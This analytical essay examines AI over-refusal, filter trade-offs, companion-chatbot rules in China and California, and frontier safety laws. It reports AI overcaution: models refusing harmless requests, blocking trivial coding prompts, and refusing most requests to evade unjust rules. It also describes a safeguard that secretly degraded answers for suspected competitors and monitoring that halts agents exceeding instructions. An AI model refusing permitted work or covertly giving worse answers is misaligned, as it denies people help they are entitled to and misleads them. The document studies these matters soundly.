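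Fallback means passing a flagged request to a weaker model, so users still get an answer, but not from the model they chose. Anthropic does this with its Claude Opus 5.5 model. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks go to the older Opus 4.8.

Warnings are the mildest of these controls. Some laws require them, including the rules for companion chatbots, and developers train models to add others. Too many warnings can make a useful answer hard to find. OpenAI claims that Astra adds fewer "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats" than its predecessors. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5 lists "wet blanket" responses as an exception to the model's general improvement.

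### What a stricter filter costs

Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so even when a filter has a low error rate, most of the requests it blocks are harmless. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Moderate setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 95% | 99% |
| Share of harmless requests wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 5% |
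| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 99 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 5,000 | about 50,000 |

About one in 54 blocked requests is harmful under the moderate setting, compared with about one in 500 under the strict setting. The strict setting blocks four more harmful requests and about 45,000 more harmless ones.

Whether the strict setting is worthwhile depends on how much harm the requests could do. If each harmful request would cause $1,000 of damage and each false refusal wastes 50 cents of someone's time, the strict setting prevents $4,000 of damage but wastes $22,500 worth of time. If one of those four harmful requests could help someone start an epidemic, the strict setting is well worth using. A high rate of false refusals is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a developer is deliberately making its product worse.

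Suppose the law allows a chatbot to answer no more than 10 per cent of harmful requests. Both settings comply, and so would a chatbot that refused everything. The law limits only how many harmful requests the chatbot answers, so the product's quality is up to the developer.

Penalties can push the developer towards the strict setting. If it pays a $2,000 fine for each harmful request it misses and loses 2 cents for each harmless one it blocks, the strict setting saves $8,000 in fines and costs $900 in blocked harmless requests. The developer would choose that setting to save money, even with no wish to discredit the law, so this is cost-driven degradation. Competition could change the result if refusals drive customers away.

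Developers openly accept some false refusals in order to catch more attacks. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block out of caution. It set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for its earlier models, to be more confident that the classifiers would catch real attacks.

### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers usually measure over-refusal by sending a model harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many it refuses. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reviews the main tests. XSTest, from 2024, has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. OR-Bench expanded the approach to 80,000 prompts and tested 32 models. The rank correlation between safety and over-refusal was 0.89, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by safety and by over-refusal gave the same order.

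That result describes an earlier generation of models. It also compares different models at one time, so it doesn't prove that a developer must accept more false refusals to make its next model safer. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found that language models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. If so, developers may be able to correct unnecessary refusals without weakening a model's ability to recognise danger.

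Newer benchmarks use harder cases. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues published 16,000 queries that seem toxic, along with responses that reason through them. CASE-Bench, also from 2025, presents the same question in different contexts. Commercial models missed changes of context that people noticed. An invented example of such a change is a question about poisons that comes from a toxicologist in one version and from someone angry with a neighbour in another.

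Some safety benchmarks do not measure over-refusal. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws 314 categories of risk from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and tests models on 5,694 risky prompts written to match. A model gets full marks for refusing and none for helping, even if it adds an ethical disclaimer, so a model that refused every request would score 100 per cent. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89 per cent of the prompts and DBRX Instruct, the lowest scorer, 15 per cent. One prompt asks for a loan decision based on the applicant's income and credit score, which a bank employee might legitimately request. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that complete refusal may not be ideal, but a regulator that adopted their score as its only standard would have written the same rule as in the filter example.

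### Figures from Astra and Opus 5.5

Developers now report over-refusal in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. OpenAI gives these results for biology:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk requests handled safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use requests handled safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

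Dual-use requests can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Astra is much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol but refuses 2.2 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 1.1 per cent for Sol. It does better than GPT-5.5 on all three measures, so safety and usefulness can improve together over two generations even if one declines slightly from one generation to the next.

These figures cover the model without its classifiers. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. SecureBio included "soft" refusals, in which the model replies without really answering, so its test is stricter than one that counts only explicit refusals.

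OpenAI claims in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. That claim covers a broader set of subjects, so it can be true even though Astra handles biology requests worse. The average user would never notice the decline, but a virologist might encounter it every day.

A model can also score well on safety by refusing requests in general, including legitimate ones. OpenAI warns that this may explain some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model.

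Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) says the model "rarely over-refused benign requests" in standard tests. In coding and computer tasks without the usual extra safeguards, it helped with harmless and dual-use security work more often than any other model Anthropic tested, and it also refused malicious requests least often. In the finished product, however, classifiers divert most cybersecurity work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it has temporarily widened the safety margin while it works to reduce false alarms. The model's low over-refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to what a security engineer will experience with the product.

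### Refusing to help people break bad rules

Most benchmarks count a refusal as wrong only if the request was harmless. Pattison and colleagues studied a more contentious kind, which they call blind refusal, by testing whether models would help people evade a rule that does not deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families.

They sorted the reasons for breaking a rule into four groups:

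- The body that made the rule had no authority to do so.
- The rule itself is unfair, arbitrary or obsolete.
- The rule is sound, but someone is applying it unfairly.
- The rule is valid, but this person has a good reason to break it.

A fifth group of cases, in which the rules were just, served as a control. The researchers combined these groups with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords, clubs and employers. An AI model wrote the cases as informal requests for help, and automated checks rejected those in which the injustice was not obvious or the method of evasion gave a model a separate reason to refuse. The researchers put the remaining 1,290 cases to 18 versions of models from seven families. GPT-5.4 classified the answers with the models' identities hidden. Two people checked 200 of its classifications and almost always agreed with it on whether an answer helped.

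The models refused 75.4 per cent of requests for help evading a bad rule. This figure includes deflections, such as expressing sympathy and suggesting a lawyer without explaining how to do what the person wanted. Answering more than half of these requests required knowledge that could be dangerous for other reasons, such as how to get past a security system. The models still refused 59.6 per cent of the rest.

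The GPT-5.4 versions helped with between 7.7 and 10.8 per cent of requests to evade bad rules, while Grok-4 helped with 58 per cent. Grok-4 also helped with a third of requests to evade just rules, so it was more permissive but not much better at distinguishing bad rules from just ones. Claude and Gemini were better at this, though no model was good at it.

By GPT-5.4's count, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed in 57.5 per cent of the bad-rule cases. The human reviewers found that it overcounted, so the true share is probably lower. Even so, many models identified a problem with the rule and refused anyway.

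These refusals are not comparable with Astra's 2.2 per cent in biology, because the people in these cases really were asking for help to break rules, and a developer could reasonably decide to keep its chatbot out of their disputes. The cases were also synthetic, and the researchers used the models without the extra instructions that developers often add in their own apps. But the study helps to distinguish refusals required by law from those that result from a company's choices. Probably no law would require a chatbot to protect a club's house rules, so refusals in such cases most likely come from training.

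### Restrictions that developers chose

The complaints about Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 also concerned a company's own policy. SC Media, summarising a report in The Register, counted more than 30 complaints that month about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Users said a new classifier meant to enforce Anthropic's acceptable use policy was blocking ordinary software development, structural biology and teaching materials on cybersecurity.

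In a forum post, *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reported that asking the model to change a setting from true to false, or to write "Hello, world!", produced a message that Anthropic's Usage Policy had blocked the request. The message appeared more often when the user repeated the same prompt. Since the prompt had not changed, something else must have affected the result, perhaps the earlier conversation or a software fault.

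The thirty complaints show that a developer's own policy can cause refusals that its users consider absurd, but not how common the problem was, because people don't post complaints about requests that go through. The message named Anthropic's policy as the reason, so users had little cause to blame a regulator.

OpenAI restricted Astra more deliberately. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version is limited to defensive work, such as checking code for security flaws, and will not create exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Security professionals write exploits too, to find out whether a flaw is dangerous enough to fix first. OpenAI offers some of them fuller access through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and its system card compares the two:

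| Share of tasks Astra completed | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra is clearly capable of these tasks, so nearly all of the difference comes from OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI bases them on its Preparedness Framework, under which Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That is a serious reason for caution, but under the restrictions Astra will almost always refuse a security engineer who has a harmless purpose and no special access.

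### Why outsiders can seldom identify the cause

A refusal can result from a legal duty, a company policy or a mistake, and users often can't tell which. Rentier Digital's blog post *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* draws on the April bug reports about Claude Code and concludes that many of the refusals had nothing to do with what users had asked. It attributes these refusals to three sentences that Anthropic adds to every file the tool reads, which the model interpreted as an order not to change the code. If this unconfirmed diagnosis is right, the refusals were errors, although to users they would have looked much like refusals caused by an overcautious classifier.

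The cause may also be material the user never typed. Anthropic explains on a help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that its classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memories, web pages and files. If an engineer asks for a summary of a security report, a single paragraph in the report could trigger a fallback. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* claims that the greeting "hello!" was enough to trigger Fable 5's safeguards. Other material in the model's context might explain this if Fable 5's classifiers work the same way, but a simple error is equally possible.

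Even professional testers can miss a fallback. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer. Testers who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with the older model's work. Testers who used Fable 5 directly through Anthropic's API got a refusal for the same kind of request, unless they had set up a fallback themselves, and had to decide whether to count the refusal as a failure.

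One of Fable 5's safeguards secretly gave worse answers to users suspected of building a rival AI model, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*. After users objected, Anthropic dropped the secrecy and promised to send flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8.

This case is closer to deliberate degradation than an ordinary false refusal, because the developer chose to make the answers worse and to hide it. It was not strategic degradation, since nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to affect a rule. Anthropic may have had a safety reason, because AI that speeds up AI research carries risks, but it also had an obvious commercial interest in hindering competitors. The restriction serves both purposes, so it cannot by itself show which mattered more.

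Users can also mistake a cost cut for a safety measure. Fortune (2026) reported in April that heavy users of Claude were complaining of mistakes and ignored instructions. Anthropic had quietly lowered the model's default effort level to save on computing, and the complaints appeared to follow that change. Users speculated about the company's motives because they could not see them.

One safeguard may serve both a voluntary commitment and a legal duty. Anthropic, for example, says that it tests models under both its own Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework. Companies often keep secret the details that would help an outsider tell the two purposes apart. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards because the full version could help attackers. Meta gave a similar reason for not publishing its letter to the Canadian regulator about how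 it blocks news. Both reasons are sound, but the secrecy also protects the companies from scrutiny.

### What developers have done about it

Developers have tried to reduce false refusals, partly by improving their filters. The two-stage checks that OpenAI uses can help. In the earlier invented example, the strict filter flags 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. If a slower, more careful model then reads everything flagged, confirms 98 per cent of the harmful requests and clears 95 per cent of the harmless ones, the system blocks about 97 harmful requests and 2,500 harmless ones. It blocks more harmful requests than the moderate setting, with half as many false refusals, but the developer has to pay for about 50,000 extra checks.

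The trade-off between safety and usefulness therefore depends partly on how much the developer will spend. A developer that blames a safety rule for its refusals may be right that its current filter can't do better, even if a more expensive one could, and any test for deliberate degradation should take this into account.

Anthropic has also adjusted its classifiers between releases. According to SecurityWeek, early data showed that at most 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback, and some of those fallbacks were presumably justified. Anthropic reported that Opus 5's rate of refusing harmless requests was among the lowest of any recent model. With the more capable Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin. It said the classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch but triggered more often than Opus 5's.

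Anthropic and OpenAI also give vetted users more access through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. These let a developer treat the same request differently depending on who makes it, which a filter based only on the text cannot do. The programmes help least when a user has no institution to vouch for them. OpenAI's biology programme, for example, is for eligible organisations, so an independent researcher with a harmless question may still get a refusal.

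An unnecessary interruption to a long task can be worse for the user than a refused question. OpenAI monitors Astra's work for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end a task. According to Notebookcheck, users of ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex can review the flagged action before the work continues, but in software connected directly to the model, the task stops. OpenAI conceded before the launch that its safeguards would cause more friction than it wanted, and said it would adjust them.

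## Rules for companion chatbots in China and California

A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or relative and keeps up the relationship from one conversation to the next. California has regulated these chatbots since January 2026 and China since 15 July 2026. Both sets of rules specify some of what users see, such as notices that they are talking to a machine. When the Chinese rules took effect, the country's two largest chatbot apps removed their custom companions altogether, although the rules allow companions for adults.

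### What China requires

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the measures with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. They cover services for the Chinese public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking, and that offer sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt, but only if they don't involve such interaction. A full translation by a Japanese law firm, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), includes these duties:

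- *Dependence:* Providers may not indulge users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. Replacing human contact may not be a goal of the service.
- *Reminders:* Providers must tell users that they are talking to AI, and warn them prominently if they show signs of dependence. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users of any age to watch the time.
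- *Minors:* Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Other companions need a parent's consent if the child is under 14. Providers must take effective measures to identify minors, and must offer a minors' mode with time limits and parental controls.
- *Crises:* If a user is clearly at risk of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- *Data:* Users must be able to copy and delete their chats.
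- *Safety assessments:* A provider must send one to the provincial regulator when it launches a companion service, adds features to it, or reaches a million registered or 100,000 monthly users.

The largest fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, and it applies only when someone's life or health has been harmed. Regulators can also order a provider to stop registering new users or to close the service, and app stores must act against apps that break the rules, removing them if necessary. These measures threaten a company as large as ByteDance much more than the fine does.

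### What the companies removed

ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen are general-purpose chatbots that also let people create agents with a fixed name, personality and tone. According to Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, these could be assistants, tutors, role-playing characters or companions. ByteDance said in 2024 that Doubao's users had created more than 8 million. Over two weeks in the summer of 2026, four companies closed such features:

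| Service | What the company closed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | User-built agents | 30 June |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Humanlike and user-created agents | 10 July |
| Miaoshi (NetEase Cloud Music) | The whole app | 14 July |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Custom agents | 15 July |

Alibaba also closed Qwen's wider agent functions on 15 July. If these included ordinary tutors and task helpers, Alibaba removed services that the rules exempt.

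Dedicated companion apps, including MiniMax's Xingye and ByteDance's Maoxiang, stayed open, but they are much smaller than Doubao. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May and Maoxiang had about 3.9 million in June, according to The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone*. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, where they could rebuild a character but not transfer its accumulated memory.

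Doubao's users could read their old conversations until 15 October. Qwen's users lost theirs when the feature closed, six days after Alibaba gave notice. Both companies had told users to save important conversations through screenshots or exports. The measures give users a right to copy their chat records, although The Next Web claims that they give no right to take data out. That right took effect on 15 July, five days after Alibaba closed Qwen's companions. There is no evidence that Alibaba chose the closing date to avoid it.

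### Caution or economy

The Chinese rules did not require any of these closures. They ban virtual partners only for minors, and ByteDance evidently thought companions could be lawful, since it kept offering them in Maoxiang. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that users suggested narrower options, such as real-name checks or paid access. China's national identity system makes age checks easier than in most countries, though children can still register with an adult's ID number.

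The companies nevertheless had reason to be careful. When the regulator published a draft, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that it might cover only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final rules still depend on the term "sustained emotional interaction", which they do not define precisely. A student who confides in a homework helper every night could turn it into a companion without its developer changing anything. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), by two Chinese legal scholars, also criticises the definitions and argues that the law should separate the duties of direct and indirect providers. That distinction matters to a platform whose users write the characters. Lv adds that the authorities had not yet published detailed standards. A platform with millions of user-written characters would have had to guess which ones the rules covered, and watch all of those for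 signs of dependence or suicidal intent.

Removing the companions was also the cheapest way to comply. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, called companions a high-risk, low-return business, according to NDTV Profit's *Beijing Edict Leaves Chinese With Virtual Lovers Heartbroken*. Doubao's companions were free, and each long conversation used ByteDance's computing power. Maoxiang sells a subscription for 25 yuan a month and had been losing users, so ByteDance could gain by sending people there.

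The size of the apps may explain why one company shut down companions in one app but kept them in another. Suppose, with invented figures, that companions bring in 10 million yuan a year for an app that earns 5 billion. If they create a 1 per cent annual chance that regulators will suspend the whole app for three months, the expected loss is 12.5 million yuan, more than the companions earn. A 200,000-yuan fine at the same odds has an expected cost of 2,000 yuan. In a separate app that earns 100 million yuan a year, the same chance of suspension has an expected cost of 250,000 yuan a year, so the companions are worth keeping there.

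In this example, a cautious manager and a stingy one would both move the companions to the small app, but only the cautious one would have a reason to restore the feature once regulators publish clear standards. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reports that Alibaba was taking Qwen's agents offline until it could work out how to comply, which implies that they might return. In September, users were still looking for substitutes.

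Maoxiang's safeguards make it harder to believe that ByteDance acted only from caution. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools* examined the app's privacy policy of 15 July, which says that the platform "may" verify a user's age and that minors' mode can start when users identify themselves as underage. Otherwise the user or a guardian has to switch it on, and a 15-year-old who wants a virtual boyfriend has good reason not to. ByteDance may check more in practice than its policy promises, but if it doesn't, Maoxiang probably falls short of the duty to identify minors effectively. According to a Beijing Daily investigation, minors' mode leaves only four characters: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a homework helper and a tutor in classical Chinese.

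### Who took the blame

Doubao's notice, as quoted by Chen, attributed the closure to "product function adjustments". Lv reports that both companies cited uncertainty about the rules, but does not quote either company. Both explanations are far milder than Apple's statement about Siri AI. A Chinese company has little to gain from a public quarrel with its regulator, and user anger is unlikely to get the rules repealed. The closures therefore look like cost-driven degradation, motivated partly by legal caution, rather than an attempt to discredit the law.

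Users directed much of their anger at the companies. In Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, a 24-year-old postgraduate said she understood the business and regulatory reasons for the shutdown, but that its bluntness disregarded users' rights and emotional investment. Others joined a rights-protection group, and on 1 August users posted their opposition on the social network Xiaohongshu. Some partly blamed regulation. A 21-year-old student told NDTV Profit that she would not invest her emotions in AI again, because platforms could always face a crackdown. These accounts probably understate resentment of the government, since criticising a company is safer in China than criticising the state.

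### Harm prevented and users lost

Neither ByteDance nor Alibaba has published how many people lost a companion. One of them, a 19-year-old student named Yan Yongqi, had exchanged 280,000 messages with her virtual boyfriend and told NDTV Profit that she felt unable to go on living. The postgraduate interviewed by Sixth Tone had talked to her character for more than five hours a day and credited it with pulling her out of a spiral of self-doubt.

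These stories can support either side, because someone who despairs at losing a chatbot may have been better off with it or may have had the dependence that the regulators feared. One woman had modelled an agent on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She told Sixth Tone that the chats became an addiction and made her cling to the past, but she grieved when they ended and paid for a replacement on another platform. If many users did the same, the closures may have moved the dependence to other apps instead of ending it.

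Two surveys bear on the question, but neither measured what happened after the shutdown. The Tencent Research Institute found that more than 70 per cent of young internet users had experienced dependence on AI at some point, and that about 23 per cent relied on it regularly. The Next Web describes a survey of 612 users of companion apps in mainland China, in which people who were more attached to their companion were less lonely and had higher wellbeing. But it covered only one point in time, so it cannot show whether companions reduce loneliness.

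Some parents were relieved, according to Just Security, because their small children had been using companions heavily. For adults, the closures went beyond the aims of the rules. The measures encourage providers to develop companionship for elderly people, so any older person who lost a companion on Doubao lost a service that regulators wanted to promote. The closures also affected people who used agents for other purposes. A writer in Tianjin had used hers to develop plots with her own fictional characters. She tried Maoxiang but gave up because it showed advertisements and the characters kept breaking role.

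### What California requires

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), is much narrower. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. The operator must also keep a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and must publish the details. It must warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

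Three further duties apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor. It must:

- tell the minor that the chatbot is AI
- remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

The legislature weakened SB 243 late in its passage. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments dropped the reminders for users not known to be minors, replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and exempted smart speakers and video games. The bill lost some supporters as a result. For five hours of uninterrupted conversation, China's rules require two reminders, while SB 243 requires one if the operator knows the user is a minor and none if the user is an adult. SB 243 also lacks an equivalent of China's ban on encouraging emotional dependence. From January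 2027, Oregon and Washington will prohibit some manipulative techniques, such as messages in which the chatbot acts as if the user has abandoned it, but only for minors.

Operators could owe more in California than in China. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If 100,000 users each proved that one violation injured them, the operator would owe at least $100 million. The need to prove injury limits this risk, because a missed reminder doesn't necessarily injure anyone.

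SB 243 leaves room for operators to comply with its letter but not its purpose. An operator that never asks users' ages will know of few minors, and so will have to send few reminders. SB 300, a 2026 bill to amend the law, may not fix this. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would make the duties depend on "actual knowledge" that a user is a minor, while tightening the rules on sexual material. The industry group TechNet opposed the bill.

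An operator could also follow the crisis rule with a crude filter that shows a helpline number and ends the conversation whenever the word "suicide" appears. That would interrupt a student writing about *Romeo and Juliet*. SB 243 requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", which the law firm ZwillGen takes as a sign that simple keyword filters will not be enough. From July 2027, operators must report the number of crisis referrals from the previous year. A crude filter would produce more referrals than a careful one, so a high number will not be evidence that the protocol saved lives.

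### ChatGPT and Character.AI

OpenAI's safeguards for teenagers go further than SB 243 in some respects. Just Security reports that ChatGPT can place a user in a restricted version if it estimates that the user is probably under 18, whereas the law's duties to minors begin only when the operator knows that the user is a minor. The restricted version limits sexual and romantic role-play, graphic content and depictions of self-harm. If a user is in acute distress, OpenAI may alert a parent whose account is linked to the user's or, in rare cases, the police. SB 243 was not necessarily the reason for these measures, because OpenAI was also facing lawsuits, including one from the family of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide.

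Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. California's governor had signed SB 243 about two weeks earlier. The law did not require this change, and the company did not claim that it did. It cited news reports and regulators' questions about how such conversations affect teenagers.

Lawsuits gave Character.AI a stronger reason to act. Families had accused both it and OpenAI of fostering dangerous emotional dependence and, in extreme cases, of contributing to suicides, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. Damages for a death could far exceed $1,000, and reminders every three hours would not have protected the company from such a claim. If the danger lies in the attachment, filtering out sexual content or talk of self-harm doesn't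 remove it either. On that view, the ban was a reasonable precaution. It resembled China's rule against virtual partners for minors but was broader because it covered all open-ended chat.

ChatGPT's restricted version for teenagers was a narrower option than a ban, but it may have suited Character.AI less well. A general assistant without romantic role-play is still useful to a teenager, whereas conversation with characters was Character.AI's main product. The ban saved the company from having to make that product safe for teenagers, but lost it some of its audience. How much the ban benefits teenagers depends on how well the company can tell their age. A teenager who passes as an adult keeps the companion and gets none of the break reminders that SB 243 would otherwise require, because the operator doesn't know that the user is a minor.

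## Frontier AI safety laws and the incentive to degrade

The main safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, require them to assess dangers, publish how they deal with those dangers and report serious incidents. These laws mostly don't dictate what appears on a user's screen, whereas the rules for companion chatbots dictate some of it. A frontier developer could still blame the law when its chatbot refuses a harmless question, but it would have little basis for doing so.

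### What the four laws require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 53 requires a model's provider to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must run tests that include simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

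California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The statute, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), concerns "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers.

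New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain similar duties. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law largely follows the other two states in requiring a published framework, transparency reports, incident reports and registration with the state. It also introduces the first compulsory outside audit in the United States, requiring developers with revenue above $500 million to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois duties on frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

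Users see almost none of this work. An audit of a developer's framework doesn't make its chatbot refuse a chemistry question. If the developer raised prices to pay for the audit, or released a model late because its transparency report wasn't ready, it could fairly blame the law. But none of the four laws lists requests that a model must decline, so the developer could not fairly blame them for a particular refusal.

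The duties to reduce risk affect users more directly. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must implement their frameworks, including the parts on mitigation, which can include filters. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to block 99 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons. If it later loosens its filter to block only 95 per cent, it may break the law. It could therefore truthfully tell frustrated biologists that it has a legal duty to keep the filter strict. But the developer chose the 99 per cent target itself, and it could have also promised in the framework to refuse no more than 1 per cent of harmless biology questions.

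Fear of fines is also a weak excuse for a very strict filter. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the penalties, which reach $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.6 per cent of that revenue.

A developer could avoid the EU's duties by not offering its model there, much as Apple kept Siri AI off European iPhones. Withholding a model from individual US states is less practical. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that developers release their models nationwide, so the three state laws together work like a national standard.

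### Would degradation pay?

A frontier developer could gain a great deal from the repeal of a strict safety law. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public when the American government restricted its best models in June 2026. Such a company could lose both sales and its lead over competitors if a rule delayed every new model by a month.

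Regulators would also struggle to prove that a developer had made its model worse than the law required. In the June dispute, Anthropic considered a reported weakness in its safeguards minor, while officials considered it a threat to national security. If experts can disagree so widely about one weakness, a developer can usually find a reasonable argument for a stricter filter. Because users seldom learn why a model refused a request, few could contradict a developer that blamed the law.

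The main argument against degrading a product is the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and would gain $2 billion from repeal. If extra refusals reduce its revenue by 1 per cent for a year, it loses $200 million. Under the payoff condition set out at the start, it would have to raise the chance of repeal by 10 percentage points to break even. Rivals that kept their chatbots helpful could also take its customers.

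Customers do have alternatives. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June, it recommended its older Opus 4.8 in the error message, and OpenAI and Google were also selling capable models. A business that has built its software around one model can't switch quickly, but heavy users who pay for each request can at least take their next project to another developer, and losing them would hurt a developer most.

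OpenAI and Anthropic have also supported some of these rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, and both companies signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. A company also has less reason to discredit a law it helped to write, and Rewind 93.5 reports that legislators amended the Illinois bill partly to meet concerns from Anthropic and others. The changes clarified who could carry out the audits, what they should cover and how auditors should protect confidential information.

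This support may not prove much, because large developers already publish safety frameworks and system cards, so the laws require little that is new. The same companies might fight a law that specified which requests to refuse. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that favour it over competitors. If he is right, Anthropic's motives are selfish, but it would still want the rules to survive.

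### Doing more than the law requires

Companies that dislike a possible rule can instead voluntarily do more than the law requires, to reduce demand for a stricter law. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this tactic on environmental activists, political officials and ordinary citizens. They asked whether people supported strict measures such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described companies that had agreed to regulate themselves and asked again. The descriptions varied in how much the companies promised (30 or 70 per cent recycled content) and how many took part (half or all of them).

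Researchers used the answers to simulate political contests (summarised in Malhotra 2019). Supporters of strict rules won 68 per cent of the contests when companies did not regulate themselves, 16 per cent when every company made the weak promise, and 4 per cent when every company made the demanding one. Promises from only half of the industry made little difference. People seemed to care more about how many companies took part than about what they promised.

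These percentages come from simulated contests over packaging, so they can't be carried over to AI. But if the pattern holds, frontier developers have an easier way to weaken demand for a strict law than annoying their customers. They can all publish modest safety commitments without making their products worse.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that AI companies already use safety work in this way. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. A company avoids a law by arranging its technology so that the law applies less. For instance, Google and Mastercard agreed in 2018 to match online advertising data with purchases in shops. They combined the data in encrypted form, which companies can argue is no longer personal information under privacy law.

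Companies can try to change the law by presenting their own technical methods as a substitute for binding rules. Yew and Judge's main example is testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. Developers promise to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level in their tests, but they choose the levels and often the tests. In 2024, when California was considering a stricter bill, SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the immaturity of such testing as a reason not to pass overly prescriptive laws too early. In 2021, Google responded to the draft AI Act by asking the EU to exclude open-source software from its scope. The final Act exempts many open-source systems, though not high-risk ones.

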